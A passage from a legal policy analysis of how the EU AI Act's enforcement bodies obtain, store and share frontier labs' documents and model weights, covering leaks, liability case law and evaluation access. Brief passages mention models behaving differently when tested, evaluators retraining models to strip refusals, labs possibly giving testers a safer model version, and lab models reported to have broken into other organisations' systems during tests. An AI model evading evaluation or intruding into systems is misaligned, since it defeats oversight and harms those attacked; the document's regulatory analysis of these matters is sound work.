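Article 78 contains no comparable rule for a frontier lab's documents. Yet a current description of how a lab protects its weights, or a detailed account of how its model helped with a dangerous biological task, could do at least as much damage if leaked as the documentation for an asylum system. If such material stayed on the lab's premises, a break-in at a regulator would not expose it. EU case law gives some support for limiting circulation. In the Dutch gas case, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that protecting a company's business secrets can limit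 the Commission's duty to pass documents to national authorities.

There are good objections to extending the rule to every document from a lab. When the police are the provider, one public body is visiting another, but at a lab an official would depend on the company under investigation for access, and the company could see which pages interested her. Many of the labs are based in the United States, so officials would have to travel there unless the labs opened reading rooms in Europe. Clearance takes time and could exclude some of the academics whose expertise the authorities need. Companies in other industries might fairly ask why their secrets deserve less protection.

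The case is much stronger for a small category of documents, such as current security plans and instructions that would help someone carry out an attack. The AI Office could ask to inspect these on a screen, keep written notes under stricter controls, and take copies only when it needs evidence. This would not require changing Article 78(3), because "adequate" security can mean stricter protection for more dangerous documents.

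### What labs must do to protect their models

Labs have a similarly general duty. Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. But the Code of Practice explains what "adequate" means for labs in much more detail than any document under the AI Act does for authorities.

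A lab that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security must set a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the lab expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The Code does not expressly require every lab to withstand a foreign intelligence service, but a lab that expects one to try to steal its weights should include it.

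The Code also lists specific measures. A lab should keep a register of the devices and locations that store its weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them, check the backgrounds of those people, and test its defences through simulated attacks. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since stealing such a model would add little danger.

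A lab that does not sign the Code must show in another way that its security is adequate. The AI Office can fine a model provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An authority could not simply adopt the Code as its standard, because most of the Code's detailed measures protect weights, which authorities will seldom hold. The Code covers a lab's own copy of a risk assessment in less detail. Weights are large files that run on a limited number of machines, so a lab can watch for unusual transfers. A risk assessment may fit in an email, and the people who evaluate it have to open it. An authority would therefore benefit more from carefully controlling who can read and copy an assessment than from specialised hardware.

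But an authority could also take the Code's first step. Before the AI Office receives a lab's security plan, it could decide which attackers it must keep out. These should include at least the attackers named in the lab's own security goal, because the plan could help those attackers reach the weights.

### Fines and warnings after a leak

The AI Act's penalties are designed mainly for companies. Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for infringements by "operators", which means providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. A market surveillance authority that loses a lab's documents is not acting as an operator. Member states must also decide how far public bodies can face fines, but the Act does not require them to create a fine for a breach of Article 78.

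Under Article 100, the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions over the AI systems they provide or use. The article gives the Supervisor no clear power to fine the Commission for leaking a lab's documents. Notified bodies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching their duties under Article 31, including the duty to have proper confidentiality procedures. A private notified body might therefore face a large fine under the Act for a failure that would not expose a public authority to any fine.

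Individual officials who leak a document can face disciplinary action and, in some countries, prosecution. In Germany an official who discloses an official secret and endangers important public interests can go to prison for up to five years. These penalties may deter deliberate leaks, but they do little about an authority that has neglected its computer systems for years.

Articles 70 and 78 do not require an authority to tell a lab that somebody has stolen its documents. Regulation 2023/2841 requires an EU institution to report a significant incident to CERT-EU, the institutions' cybersecurity service, within 24 hours of discovering it. NIS2 requires a body to report such incidents to the national cybersecurity authorities and, in some cases, to inform the recipients of its services, but a company under investigation is not obviously one of those recipients. If the stolen file contains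 personal data, data-protection law may require a warning to the people it identifies, such as the lab's engineers, but that is not a duty to warn the lab about its trade secrets.

The labs' reporting duties are stricter. Under the Code, a lab that suffers a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights, should normally send the AI Office a first report within five days. A matching duty for authorities would be useful because a lab can often limit the damage if it learns of a theft quickly. It can change passwords, move equipment or repair a weakness described in the stolen plan. There may be good reasons to wait, for example if police are watching the intruder, but most would require only a short delay.

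### Damages from the EU

A lab that suffers a loss can try to recover it in court. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in the course of their duties. The claimant must prove unlawful conduct, actual damage and a causal link between them, according to Riehle's account of a case against Europol, the EU's police agency.

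The best-known leak by the Commission led to *Adams v Commission*. In February 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, wrote to the Commission about his employer's illegal practices in the vitamin market and asked it not to connect his name with the matter. The Commission investigated, and in October 1974 it gave Roche copies of documents from which the company worked out that Adams was the likely source, according to *The Price of Whistle blowing* (Fabri, 2012). In February 1975 a Commission official confirmed to Roche's lawyer that he was.

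By then Adams was in custody. Swiss police had arrested him on 31 December 1974 and held him until 21 March 1975, according to the European Parliament's *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee* (Donnez, 1980). His wife killed herself while he was in prison. A Swiss court later convicted him of economic espionage and gave him a suspended one-year sentence.

Adams sued the Commission, which argued that he had waited too long and that it had never owed him confidentiality. In 1985 the Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It also held that the Commission should have taken every possible step to warn him once it learned from Roche's lawyer that the company planned to have the informant prosecuted. But the Court halved his damages because he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him, had not kept in touch, and had returned to Switzerland despite the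 risk.

Fabri calls this reduction a serious flaw in the judgment. Adams had no right to follow the Commission's investigation, and an informant has good reason to minimize contact with investigators. The criticism is persuasive for a lone whistleblower, but a frontier lab has lawyers and security staff, so a court could more reasonably expect it to identify its most sensitive passages and to act when it hears of a leak. Compensation was also slow. According to UK Parliament's *Mr Stanley Adams*, a record of questions in the House of Lords, the British government expected the Commission to make an offer before 7 August 1986, nine months after the judgment.

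*Adams* confirms that the Union can be liable for careless handling of confidential information. A lab could also cite the case to argue that the Commission must warn it of a leak, even though Article 78 contains no such duty. That argument isn't certain to succeed, because Adams faced arrest, while a company usually faces a commercial loss.

The lab would find it harder to win a claim over a theft by hackers than over a document that an official gave away. Under the EU courts' later case law, a breach must be "sufficiently serious", which generally means that the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretion. A duty to provide "adequate" security leaves a lot of discretion, so the lab would probably have to show something like a known weakness that the Commission left open for months. It would also have to prove its loss, for instance by showing that a rival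 used the stolen method and got it from the Commission's copy.

People whose personal data leaks have an easier task. In a case about Bulgaria, Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, an adviser to the Court, proposed presuming that an organisation is at fault when an outsider gains unlawful access to personal data it holds, according to Agence Europe's *Controller can be held liable for unlawful disclosure of personal data*. The Court later held that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate. But awards can be tiny. Agence Europe's *European Commission found to have breached EU rules on personal data protection* reports that, in another case, the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 over the handling of his data on its website. The Bulgarian ruling does not help a lab whose stolen file contains only trade secrets.

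If a national authority caused the leak, the lab must normally sue in that country's courts. It can rely on national law or on the EU principle that states are liable for breaching EU law. The Court of Justice first fully addressed that liability in *Francovich* (1991), as Jean Monnet Program's *Teaching Material* (2005) explains. The lab must also know which authority to sue.

### A leak with more than one possible source

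If the AI Office shares a lab's document with a national authority and parts of it later appear for sale online, the two authorities could blame each other, and the lab might have no way to find out whose copy was stolen. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Kočner v Europol*.

After the murder of the Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée in 2018, Slovak investigators asked Europol to extract data from two phones that allegedly belonged to the businessman Marian Kočner. Europol returned the data on an encrypted hard disk. In May 2019 Slovak newspapers published material from the phones, including intimate messages between Kočner and his girlfriend. He claimed €100,000 from Europol, partly for this leak and partly because a Europol report had linked his name to "mafia lists". The General Court dismissed the claim because he had not proved that Europol's conduct caused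 the damage.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in part, and Kočner received €2,000. He had to show that unlawful processing of his data during the cooperation between Europol and Slovakia had harmed him, but not which of them was responsible. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-755/21 P* (2024), a person in his position can seek full compensation from either. Europol's management board can then decide who should ultimately bear the cost.

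The same approach would be very useful to a lab, but it may not apply. The official heading of the judgment (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) refers to Articles 49(3) and 50 of the Europol Regulation, which contain special rules on compensation for unlawful data processing, including a procedure for deciding who ultimately pays. The AI Act has no equivalent rules. *Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime* (de Coninck, 2023) connects the Europol system to violations of the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection, while a lab would usually complain about trade secrets.

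Jurisdiction is also a problem, because Article 340 allows the EU courts to order the Union, but not a member state, to pay damages. The Europol Regulation provides a way to divide the cost after one party has compensated the victim. Without such a mechanism, a court might hesitate to make the Commission pay for a leak that could have come from any of several national authorities.

A lab could still argue that the reasoning in *Kočner* extends beyond Europol. Like Kočner, it would be unable to see what happened inside the authorities. Article 340 also bases the Union's liability on principles common to the laws of the member states, and many of those laws let a victim recover the full loss from any one of several people who jointly caused it. But that rule covers damage that several parties caused, and national laws differ more on liability when only one party caused the damage and has not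 been identified.

Until a court decides the question, the authorities could make leaks easier to trace. The AI Office could keep a log of everyone who opens a lab's document and put a different hidden mark in each copy it sends out. If the document appeared online, the mark might show whose copy had leaked. The mark would not help if the thief kept the document private or published only a summary.

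## What the AI Office can demand from model providers

The AI Office usually starts with informal technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with labs since 2025. The European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and expects to continue them, perhaps more intensively, alongside its new enforcement powers. Those powers let the AI Office demand documents and answers under Article 91, test a model under Article 92, and require a lab to change or withdraw a model under Article 93.

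The AI Office can request documents about a model under Article 91. Evaluations under Article 92 can give officials and outside experts access to the model's weights, so the details of these evaluations matter most for security.

### Requests for documents and answers

*Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office request the documentation that a lab must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Office can choose to open a "structured dialogue" with the lab first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

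Article 91 sets no minimum time for a reply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request, as can national authorities that need the information for their own work. A lab may answer through its lawyers, which gives another firm a copy of the material, but the lab remains responsible for any errors in the answer.

Much of what the AI Office can ask for should already exist, because Annex XI of the Act lists what model providers must record. For a general-purpose model, the documentation covers:

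- the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters, or weights;
- the training methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them;
- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider selected it;
- the computing power and time used for training, and the energy consumed.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must also document its evaluation methods and results. Where applicable, it must describe its adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), any later adjustments to the model, and how the software components fit together. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation duty, but not if they pose systemic risk.

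Annex XI does not mention security measures, so the AI Office has to request a description of them as additional information or receive it through the Code of Practice.

### How far access to a model can go

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal warning from the scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the Board, so representatives of all 27 member states can learn that an evaluation is coming, though Article 92 does not entitle them to the provider's documents.

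A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. That dialogue could make the evaluation unnecessary, or at least show how much access the evaluation needs.

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send prompts to a model and receive its answers, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go much further. The AI Office can ask for:

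- an API or internal access;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system during use.

This can include every level of access that the lab's employees have. The lab must also make sure technical constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. For example, a very low limit on the number of prompts would probably break this rule.

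The AI Office has good technical reasons to ask for more than API access. A model may refuse a dangerous request because of its training, or a separate filter may block the answer, and evaluators who see only the refusal can't always tell which. Evaluators who can modify the weights can train the model to stop refusing, as someone who stole the model might, and then measure what it can do. Access to the model's internal workings may also help them detect whether it behaves differently during testing.

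The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions. A lab might argue that the Commission exceeded its powers by including model weights, which Article 92 does not mention. This argument looks weak because the article's wording leaves room for other technical means, but a court could still limit how often the AI Office may request weights.

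The Commission consulted the public on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The draft already included access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the consultation did not remove these most intrusive forms of access. It did lead the Commission to extend the minimum time companies have to answer its preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days, but the 50-page limit on their answers remained.

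### Switching off the lab's logs

The implementing regulation allows the AI Office to require a lab to disable any logging that could track or record the Office's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This is sensible because a lab that can read the test questions can prepare its model for them.

But labs also use logs to detect intruders. If a lab stopped all logging of an evaluator's account and someone then stole her password, the lab might not notice until long after the intrusion had ended. The risk is greater if the account gives access to a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one.

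As a compromise, the lab could stop recording prompts and answers but still record when and from where the account connects, and how much data leaves the system. The regulation permits this arrangement, because it allows the AI Office to disable logging only "to the extent necessary". However, it does not require this arrangement or require the AI Office to keep its own logs while the lab's are off.

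Other provisions are more protective. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or has access to, security procedures. The regulation also applies the security and deletion duties of Article 78(2) to these experts, so a professor who evaluates a model for the AI Office must secure the laptop she uses for the work.

### Orders and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that a provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and that the Commission can then make them binding instead of taking further action. Christoph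 compares this to competition cases that companies settle without a finding that they broke the law. A provider that wants such a settlement has an incentive to volunteer more information than the AI Office could demand.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It can do so on the basis of an apparent infringement if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law, which normally include written reasons and at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect. An authority can shorten or skip the comment period if the matter is urgent.

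Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whether a provider ignores a request, refuses access to a model or disobeys an order under Article 93. Mondaq gives the same figures. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or refusing access, which probably comes from Article 99(5), on misleading answers to national authorities and notified bodies. The difference is large for the biggest companies. Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

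It is less clear whether a lab risks a fine as soon as it ignores a request. Article 91 obliges the lab to supply the information, which suggests that it does. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would send another request if a company did not answer, and that the company would risk a fine only if it ignored that one too. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Article 75a uses the same term for requests that a company may decline, though those requests concern AI systems. Few labs are likely to refuse, because a refusal would invite a closer investigation.

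As with AI systems, the Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information to a model provider restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it. The AI Office may therefore have reason to keep providers' old answers.

### Marking secrets and opening the case file

Once the Commission has opened proceedings that may end in a fine, the implementing regulation lets it ask a provider to identify the business secrets and other confidential information in its documents. The Commission can set a deadline for the provider to justify each claim, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each deletion. If the provider fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

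The Commission can also reject a confidentiality claim because the information is not confidential or because there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must then tell the lab, which has one week to object. If the lab objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. That leaves the lab very little time to ask a court to intervene.

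This procedure controls whom the Commission may show a document to, but not how securely the Commission stores it. A lab marks a list of its suppliers and a plan of its defences in the same way, although a thief could do far more harm with the plan. Labs that answered requests before any proceedings opened could rely only on the general duty in Article 78, not on these detailed rules. They would still be wise to mark the most dangerous passages, since an official who receives hundreds of pages may not recognise them.

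The company under investigation has a right to see the evidence against it. After it receives the preliminary findings, it can obtain the documents they mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, except for the authorities' internal documents and correspondence. If the AI Office used one lab's security plan to show that a rival's protection was inadequate, the rival's outside experts might read that plan.

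The regulation places several restrictions on these readers:

- The company must give the Commission their names in advance.
- They may not be its employees.
- They may not pass on what they read or use it for other purposes.
- They and the company must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company, or with another in the same market, within three years of the end of the investigation.

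The Commission decides how outside lawyers and consultants read the file and can require them to read it on its premises. In exceptional cases it can withhold or partly black out a document if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance for the defence. A current security plan should be a strong candidate for this exception, because it would otherwise reach law firms and consultancies whose computer systems the regulation does not require anyone to inspect.

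### What signatories of the Code send without a request

Labs that have signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice send the AI Office much of their most sensitive information as a matter of routine. They submit the following:

- **A safety and security framework.** This describes how the lab assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models, including its security goal. The lab must give the AI Office access to an unredacted version within five business days of confirming it.
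- **A model report.** This explains why the lab considers a particular model safe enough to release, with its risk assessments, test results and safeguards. The lab normally submits it by the time it puts the model on the market, and can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends a shorter one first.
- **Incident reports.** The deadline for a first report ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Further reports follow until the lab has resolved the incident.

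Under the Code, a lab may redact the model report it sends to the AI Office only if national security law requires it. The lab also publishes summaries where this would help to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards from these summaries, so the AI Office holds sensitive information that is not public.

Providers must send formal documents through EU SEND, a European Commission platform. The Commission says the platform ensures the documents' confidentiality and integrity. This protects documents in transit, but their safety after they reach Brussels depends on the systems and people that handle them there.

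Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, X has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. According to Christoph, signatories can expect more trust under the Commission's guidelines, and other companies can expect more requests for information. Refusing to sign therefore does not reliably keep a company's secrets from the AI Office, but it lets the company wait for a formal request and dispute its scope, whereas signatories have agreed in advance to hand over whole reports.

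### The first requests

The AI Office first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told Euractiv about the requests by 26 August, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them that day. Virkkunen also posted about them on LinkedIn the following weekend (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), which may explain the later date.

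More than 30 companies received requests. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that these covered "two main areas". Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, in an interview published by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq give the figure of more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, which the Commission's statements contradict.

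The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests. The answers probably contained fewer dangerous secrets. According to the Act's preamble, quoted in a European Commission notice, the public summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. A company's fuller explanation could still reveal which data sources it values most.

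The safety questions were more sensitive. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they were mainly about how labs prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The AI Office also asked how much access labs give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

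The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. In October, Virkkunen said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe*, a report from the German news agency dpa. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request did not in itself mean that a company had broken the law.

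If the labs answered fully, the AI Office now has descriptions of how around ten of the world's leading AI developers guard their models. An attacker would otherwise have to break into each company separately to get them all. The answers may be general, and a broad description of a lab's policies is less useful to a thief than a network plan. But less than a month after it gained the power to demand such information, the AI Office asked about the material that most needs protection.

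### Getting access to the most advanced models

Before August 2026, the Commission could not compel a lab to let it test a model. This became controversial after the disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Such an offer is voluntary, so the company can decide who may test the model and how.

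Asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules for such models, Virkkunen said that ENISA was supporting the Commission and that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office had its full powers. About 40 of the Office's 140 staff were then working on AI safety. Agence Europe also reported that members of the European Parliament had warned that EU rules were inadequate for models like Mythos. Like Virkkunen, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, pointed to the evaluation powers that would begin in August.

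The AI Office needs enough staff, as well as legal power, to design tests, run them and protect the results. It was adding 38 people in July, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the office has also appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing. That is a reasonable start, but labs release new models often and the office must also supervise many AI systems.

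Providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission may learn about a model before its release. But it is doubtful that the Commission could then demand to test a model that the provider never offers in the EU, because the Act generally applies to companies that place models on the EU market.

American law could also limit the AI Office's access to models. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, and Virkkunen responded that Europe was "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). If a similar order stopped a lab from giving the AI Office access, the lab would have to break American law, break European law, or withdraw the model from Europe.

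The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what labs tell it. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report based on the technology site Heise, the Commission is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments but declined to give details. The most important detail for security is whether the environments will hold copies of the weights or connect to models that stay on the labs' own computers.

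### Copies, remote access and inspections at the lab

The implementing regulation lets the AI Office request access to weights but does not specify where the weights should be during the test. The table compares the main options, and its assessments are inferences from how each kind of access works.

| Form of access | What the authority is left with | Advantages for oversight | Disadvantages for oversight |
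| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of a document | The full text and any further copies | Staff can study it repeatedly and use it as evidence | It contains only what the lab chose to write |
| Copy of the weights | The model itself | Evaluators can test and modify the model in private | They need powerful hardware and may miss safeguards that the lab runs outside the model |
| Remote access to the model | Login details, prompts, answers and notes | Evaluators can test the model on the lab's hardware, with its usual safeguards on or off | The lab may see the tests or connect them to a different version |
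| Inspection at the lab | Notes and any copies that inspectors take | Inspectors can see whether security measures exist in practice | Visits are short, expensive and hard to repeat |

Remote access to a model's weights is usually better than a copy. Evaluators can retrain the model and examine its internal workings on the lab's own computers if the lab gives them deep enough access. The authority then holds no copy that could leak, and if its login details leak, the lab can cancel them.

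The AI Office would have a case for taking a copy of a model's weights if it had evidence that a lab was tampering with the tests, for instance by connecting evaluators to a safer version than the one it sells. But it could first ask for access to the hosting infrastructure and check which version is running. The AI Office also may not want a copy, because it would have to guard the weights as well as the lab does, without the lab's years of experience with its own systems.

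For security plans, the AI Office should rely on inspections rather than copies, because an inspection can provide better evidence. A provider may write that only 50 employees can access the weights, but an inspector can ask to see the current access list and test whether a former employee's account still works.

The AI Office has a weaker right to make such visits for models than for systems. Article 75a allows it to inspect premises and interview people for the AI systems under its exclusive competence, as Mondaq explains. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent power to enter a model provider's offices. The AI Office could still include a visit in the conditions it sets for access to hosting infrastructure, or accept an invitation from the lab. It would probably need the lab's cooperation for any visit in the United States, since EU officials cannot simply enforce European law there.

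Risk assessments are harder to keep at the lab, because several specialists may need to read one, compare it with earlier versions and return to it after an incident. Doing this on a lab's screen would be slow. The AI Office is therefore often justified in asking for a copy, although the copy could leave out any passage that would help someone build a weapon.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission receives copies of documents by default. They must be sent digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which proves who sent them. Post and hand delivery are allowed only in exceptional circumstances that make digital transmission impossible or exceedingly difficult. A lab can't insist on delivering its security plan by hand just because the plan is sensitive.

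A provider could still argue that a copy is not "strictly necessary" under Article 78(2). That argument should be strongest for model weights, because the Commission must specify the conditions of access in a formal decision that the provider can challenge in court. To demand a copy, the Commission would need to explain why remote access was not enough.

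## When national authorities receive information about frontier models

National authorities can obtain some of what a frontier lab tells the AI Office, and they can demand other material directly from companies. The number of authorities limits how far a document could spread, but how far it is likely to spread depends on the conditions for each transfer.

### How many authorities there are

There was still no final total in late 2026 because many governments had not finished naming their authorities. On 9 November, 15 months after the deadline, 16 of the 27 member states were late, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos's *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico. Of these, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named none, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of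 the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the governments that had missed the deadline.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act country by country, counted nine member states in June 2026 that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The nine include Hungary, where a government decree gave the two roles to the enterprise minister and the national accreditation authority, and Denmark. However, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet designated a supervisor. Sources may disagree because some count national laws while others count designations that the Commission has accepted, or because a law may cover only some of the Act's rules.

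In those nine countries, the institute's entries name at least 28 market surveillance authorities and 19 notifying authorities, and some bodies have both roles. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* adds three Italian financial supervisors, bringing the number of market surveillance authorities to at least 31. The true number is higher, because the entries for Finland and Slovenia do not name every authority.

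The figure of 2,000 in the CMS title is probably far too high. It seems to come from the Commission's lists of authorities for 38 product categories. These include cosmetics, tobacco and fertilisers, which are not among the products in Annex I of the AI Act. CMS's examples include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, neither of which is likely to need a frontier lab's documents.

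The count of bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 is much more certain, because all 27 countries have named theirs. The institute's entries add up to 213. CMS counts 208, and the two differ only on Bulgaria, Cyprus and France. The total has barely changed since May 2025, when Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights group, found 210 in 25 countries.

Countries have organised supervision very differently:

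- **Cyprus** gave both roles to its Commissioner of Communications, and has seven Article 77 bodies.
- **Ireland** has 15 market surveillance authorities and four notifying authorities. Its nine Article 77 bodies include the Environmental Protection Agency and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act*.
- **Germany** planned in June to give both roles to the Bundesnetzagentur, its federal network regulator, but has 20 Article 77 bodies.

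Ireland's arrangements matter more than its size suggests because several of the largest American AI companies have their European subsidiaries there, and some of the Omnibus's new duties require the AI Office to inform the country where a provider or its representative is based.

The authorities' staffing is hard to compare because the Act does not require anyone to publish governments' reports on their authorities' resources, which the Commission passes to the Board. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. A country that divides supervision among 15 bodies is unlikely to have that many model specialists in each.

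### What national authorities can demand directly

Market surveillance authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and data sets under Article 74(12) and, if other checks prove insufficient, its source code under Article 74(13). CMS argues that the power to demand source code is still excessive in most cases, because the code changes constantly and few authorities could interpret it.

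These powers apply to the provider of the system. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a lab's model, the national authority can demand the firm's documentation, its test data and, as a last resort, its code. In the most common case, the firm uses the model over the internet, so it has no copy of the weights and knows only what the lab tells customers about how the model works. The authority therefore learns little about the lab's secrets from direct access to the firm's material.

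However, when the lab itself provides a high-risk system that national authorities still supervise, such as a medical device or a tool for running an electricity grid, it must give the authority full access to the system's documentation. It is less clear whether the "data sets used for the development" of the system include everything the lab used to train the underlying model. A lab would argue that they cover only the data it used to adapt the model to the system. An authority could answer that the model is an essential component of the system, so the model's training data was also used to develop the system.

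The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also lets authorities demand access to software embedded in a product if they need it to assess compliance. This could matter if a lab ships a small model inside a device, because the device would contain the weights. The most capable models are too large for that and run on servers.

National authorities will have little reason to use the powers over high-risk systems before December 2027, when the main requirements for those systems begin to apply.

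### Asking the AI Office for information about a model

A national authority that is investigating a high-risk system may find that it cannot finish without information about the model underneath. Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office for help. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the procedure has several steps:

1. The authority must be unable to conclude its investigation because it lacks information about the model.
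2. It must have made "all appropriate efforts" to get that information, which would normally mean asking the software firm and probably the lab.
3. It sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
4. The AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system complies with the Act.

The last step gives the AI Office a good deal of control, because it decides what information is relevant to the national authority's request. Nothing in the paragraph entitles the authority to the whole document. If the authority asks whether a model has known weaknesses in Croatian, the AI Office can send it two pages of test results and withhold the rest of the risk assessment.

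A description of how a lab protects its weights will usually be irrelevant to whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly, but it can sometimes matter. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to tamper with their training data or pre-trained components, and it mentions "confidentiality attacks". An authority that suspects somebody of having altered the model could plausibly ask how the lab controls access to it. The AI Office could often answer with its own conclusion, for instance that it has examined the lab's access controls and found no sign of tampering. This would help the investigation without creating another copy of the security description.

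The AI Office may not have the requested information yet. Article 75(3) says that access "shall be enforced" through the national request, which implies that the Office can use its own powers to get the information from the lab. A single request from a small country could then create two new copies of the information, one in Brussels and one in that country's capital.

### Other routes from Brussels to the member states

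National bodies can learn something about a model or a system under many other provisions of the Act. In the table, "mandatory" means that the information must be passed on, and "not excluded" means that the provision makes no exception for confidential content. Article 78 still applies to the recipient.

| Provision | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Model or system | Mandatory? | Confidential content |
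| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 53(1)(a) | A request for a model's documentation | The AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation | Model | Yes, for the lab | Not excluded |
| Article 55(1)(c) | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The incident and possible corrective measures | Model | Yes, but the national part depends on the case | Not excluded |
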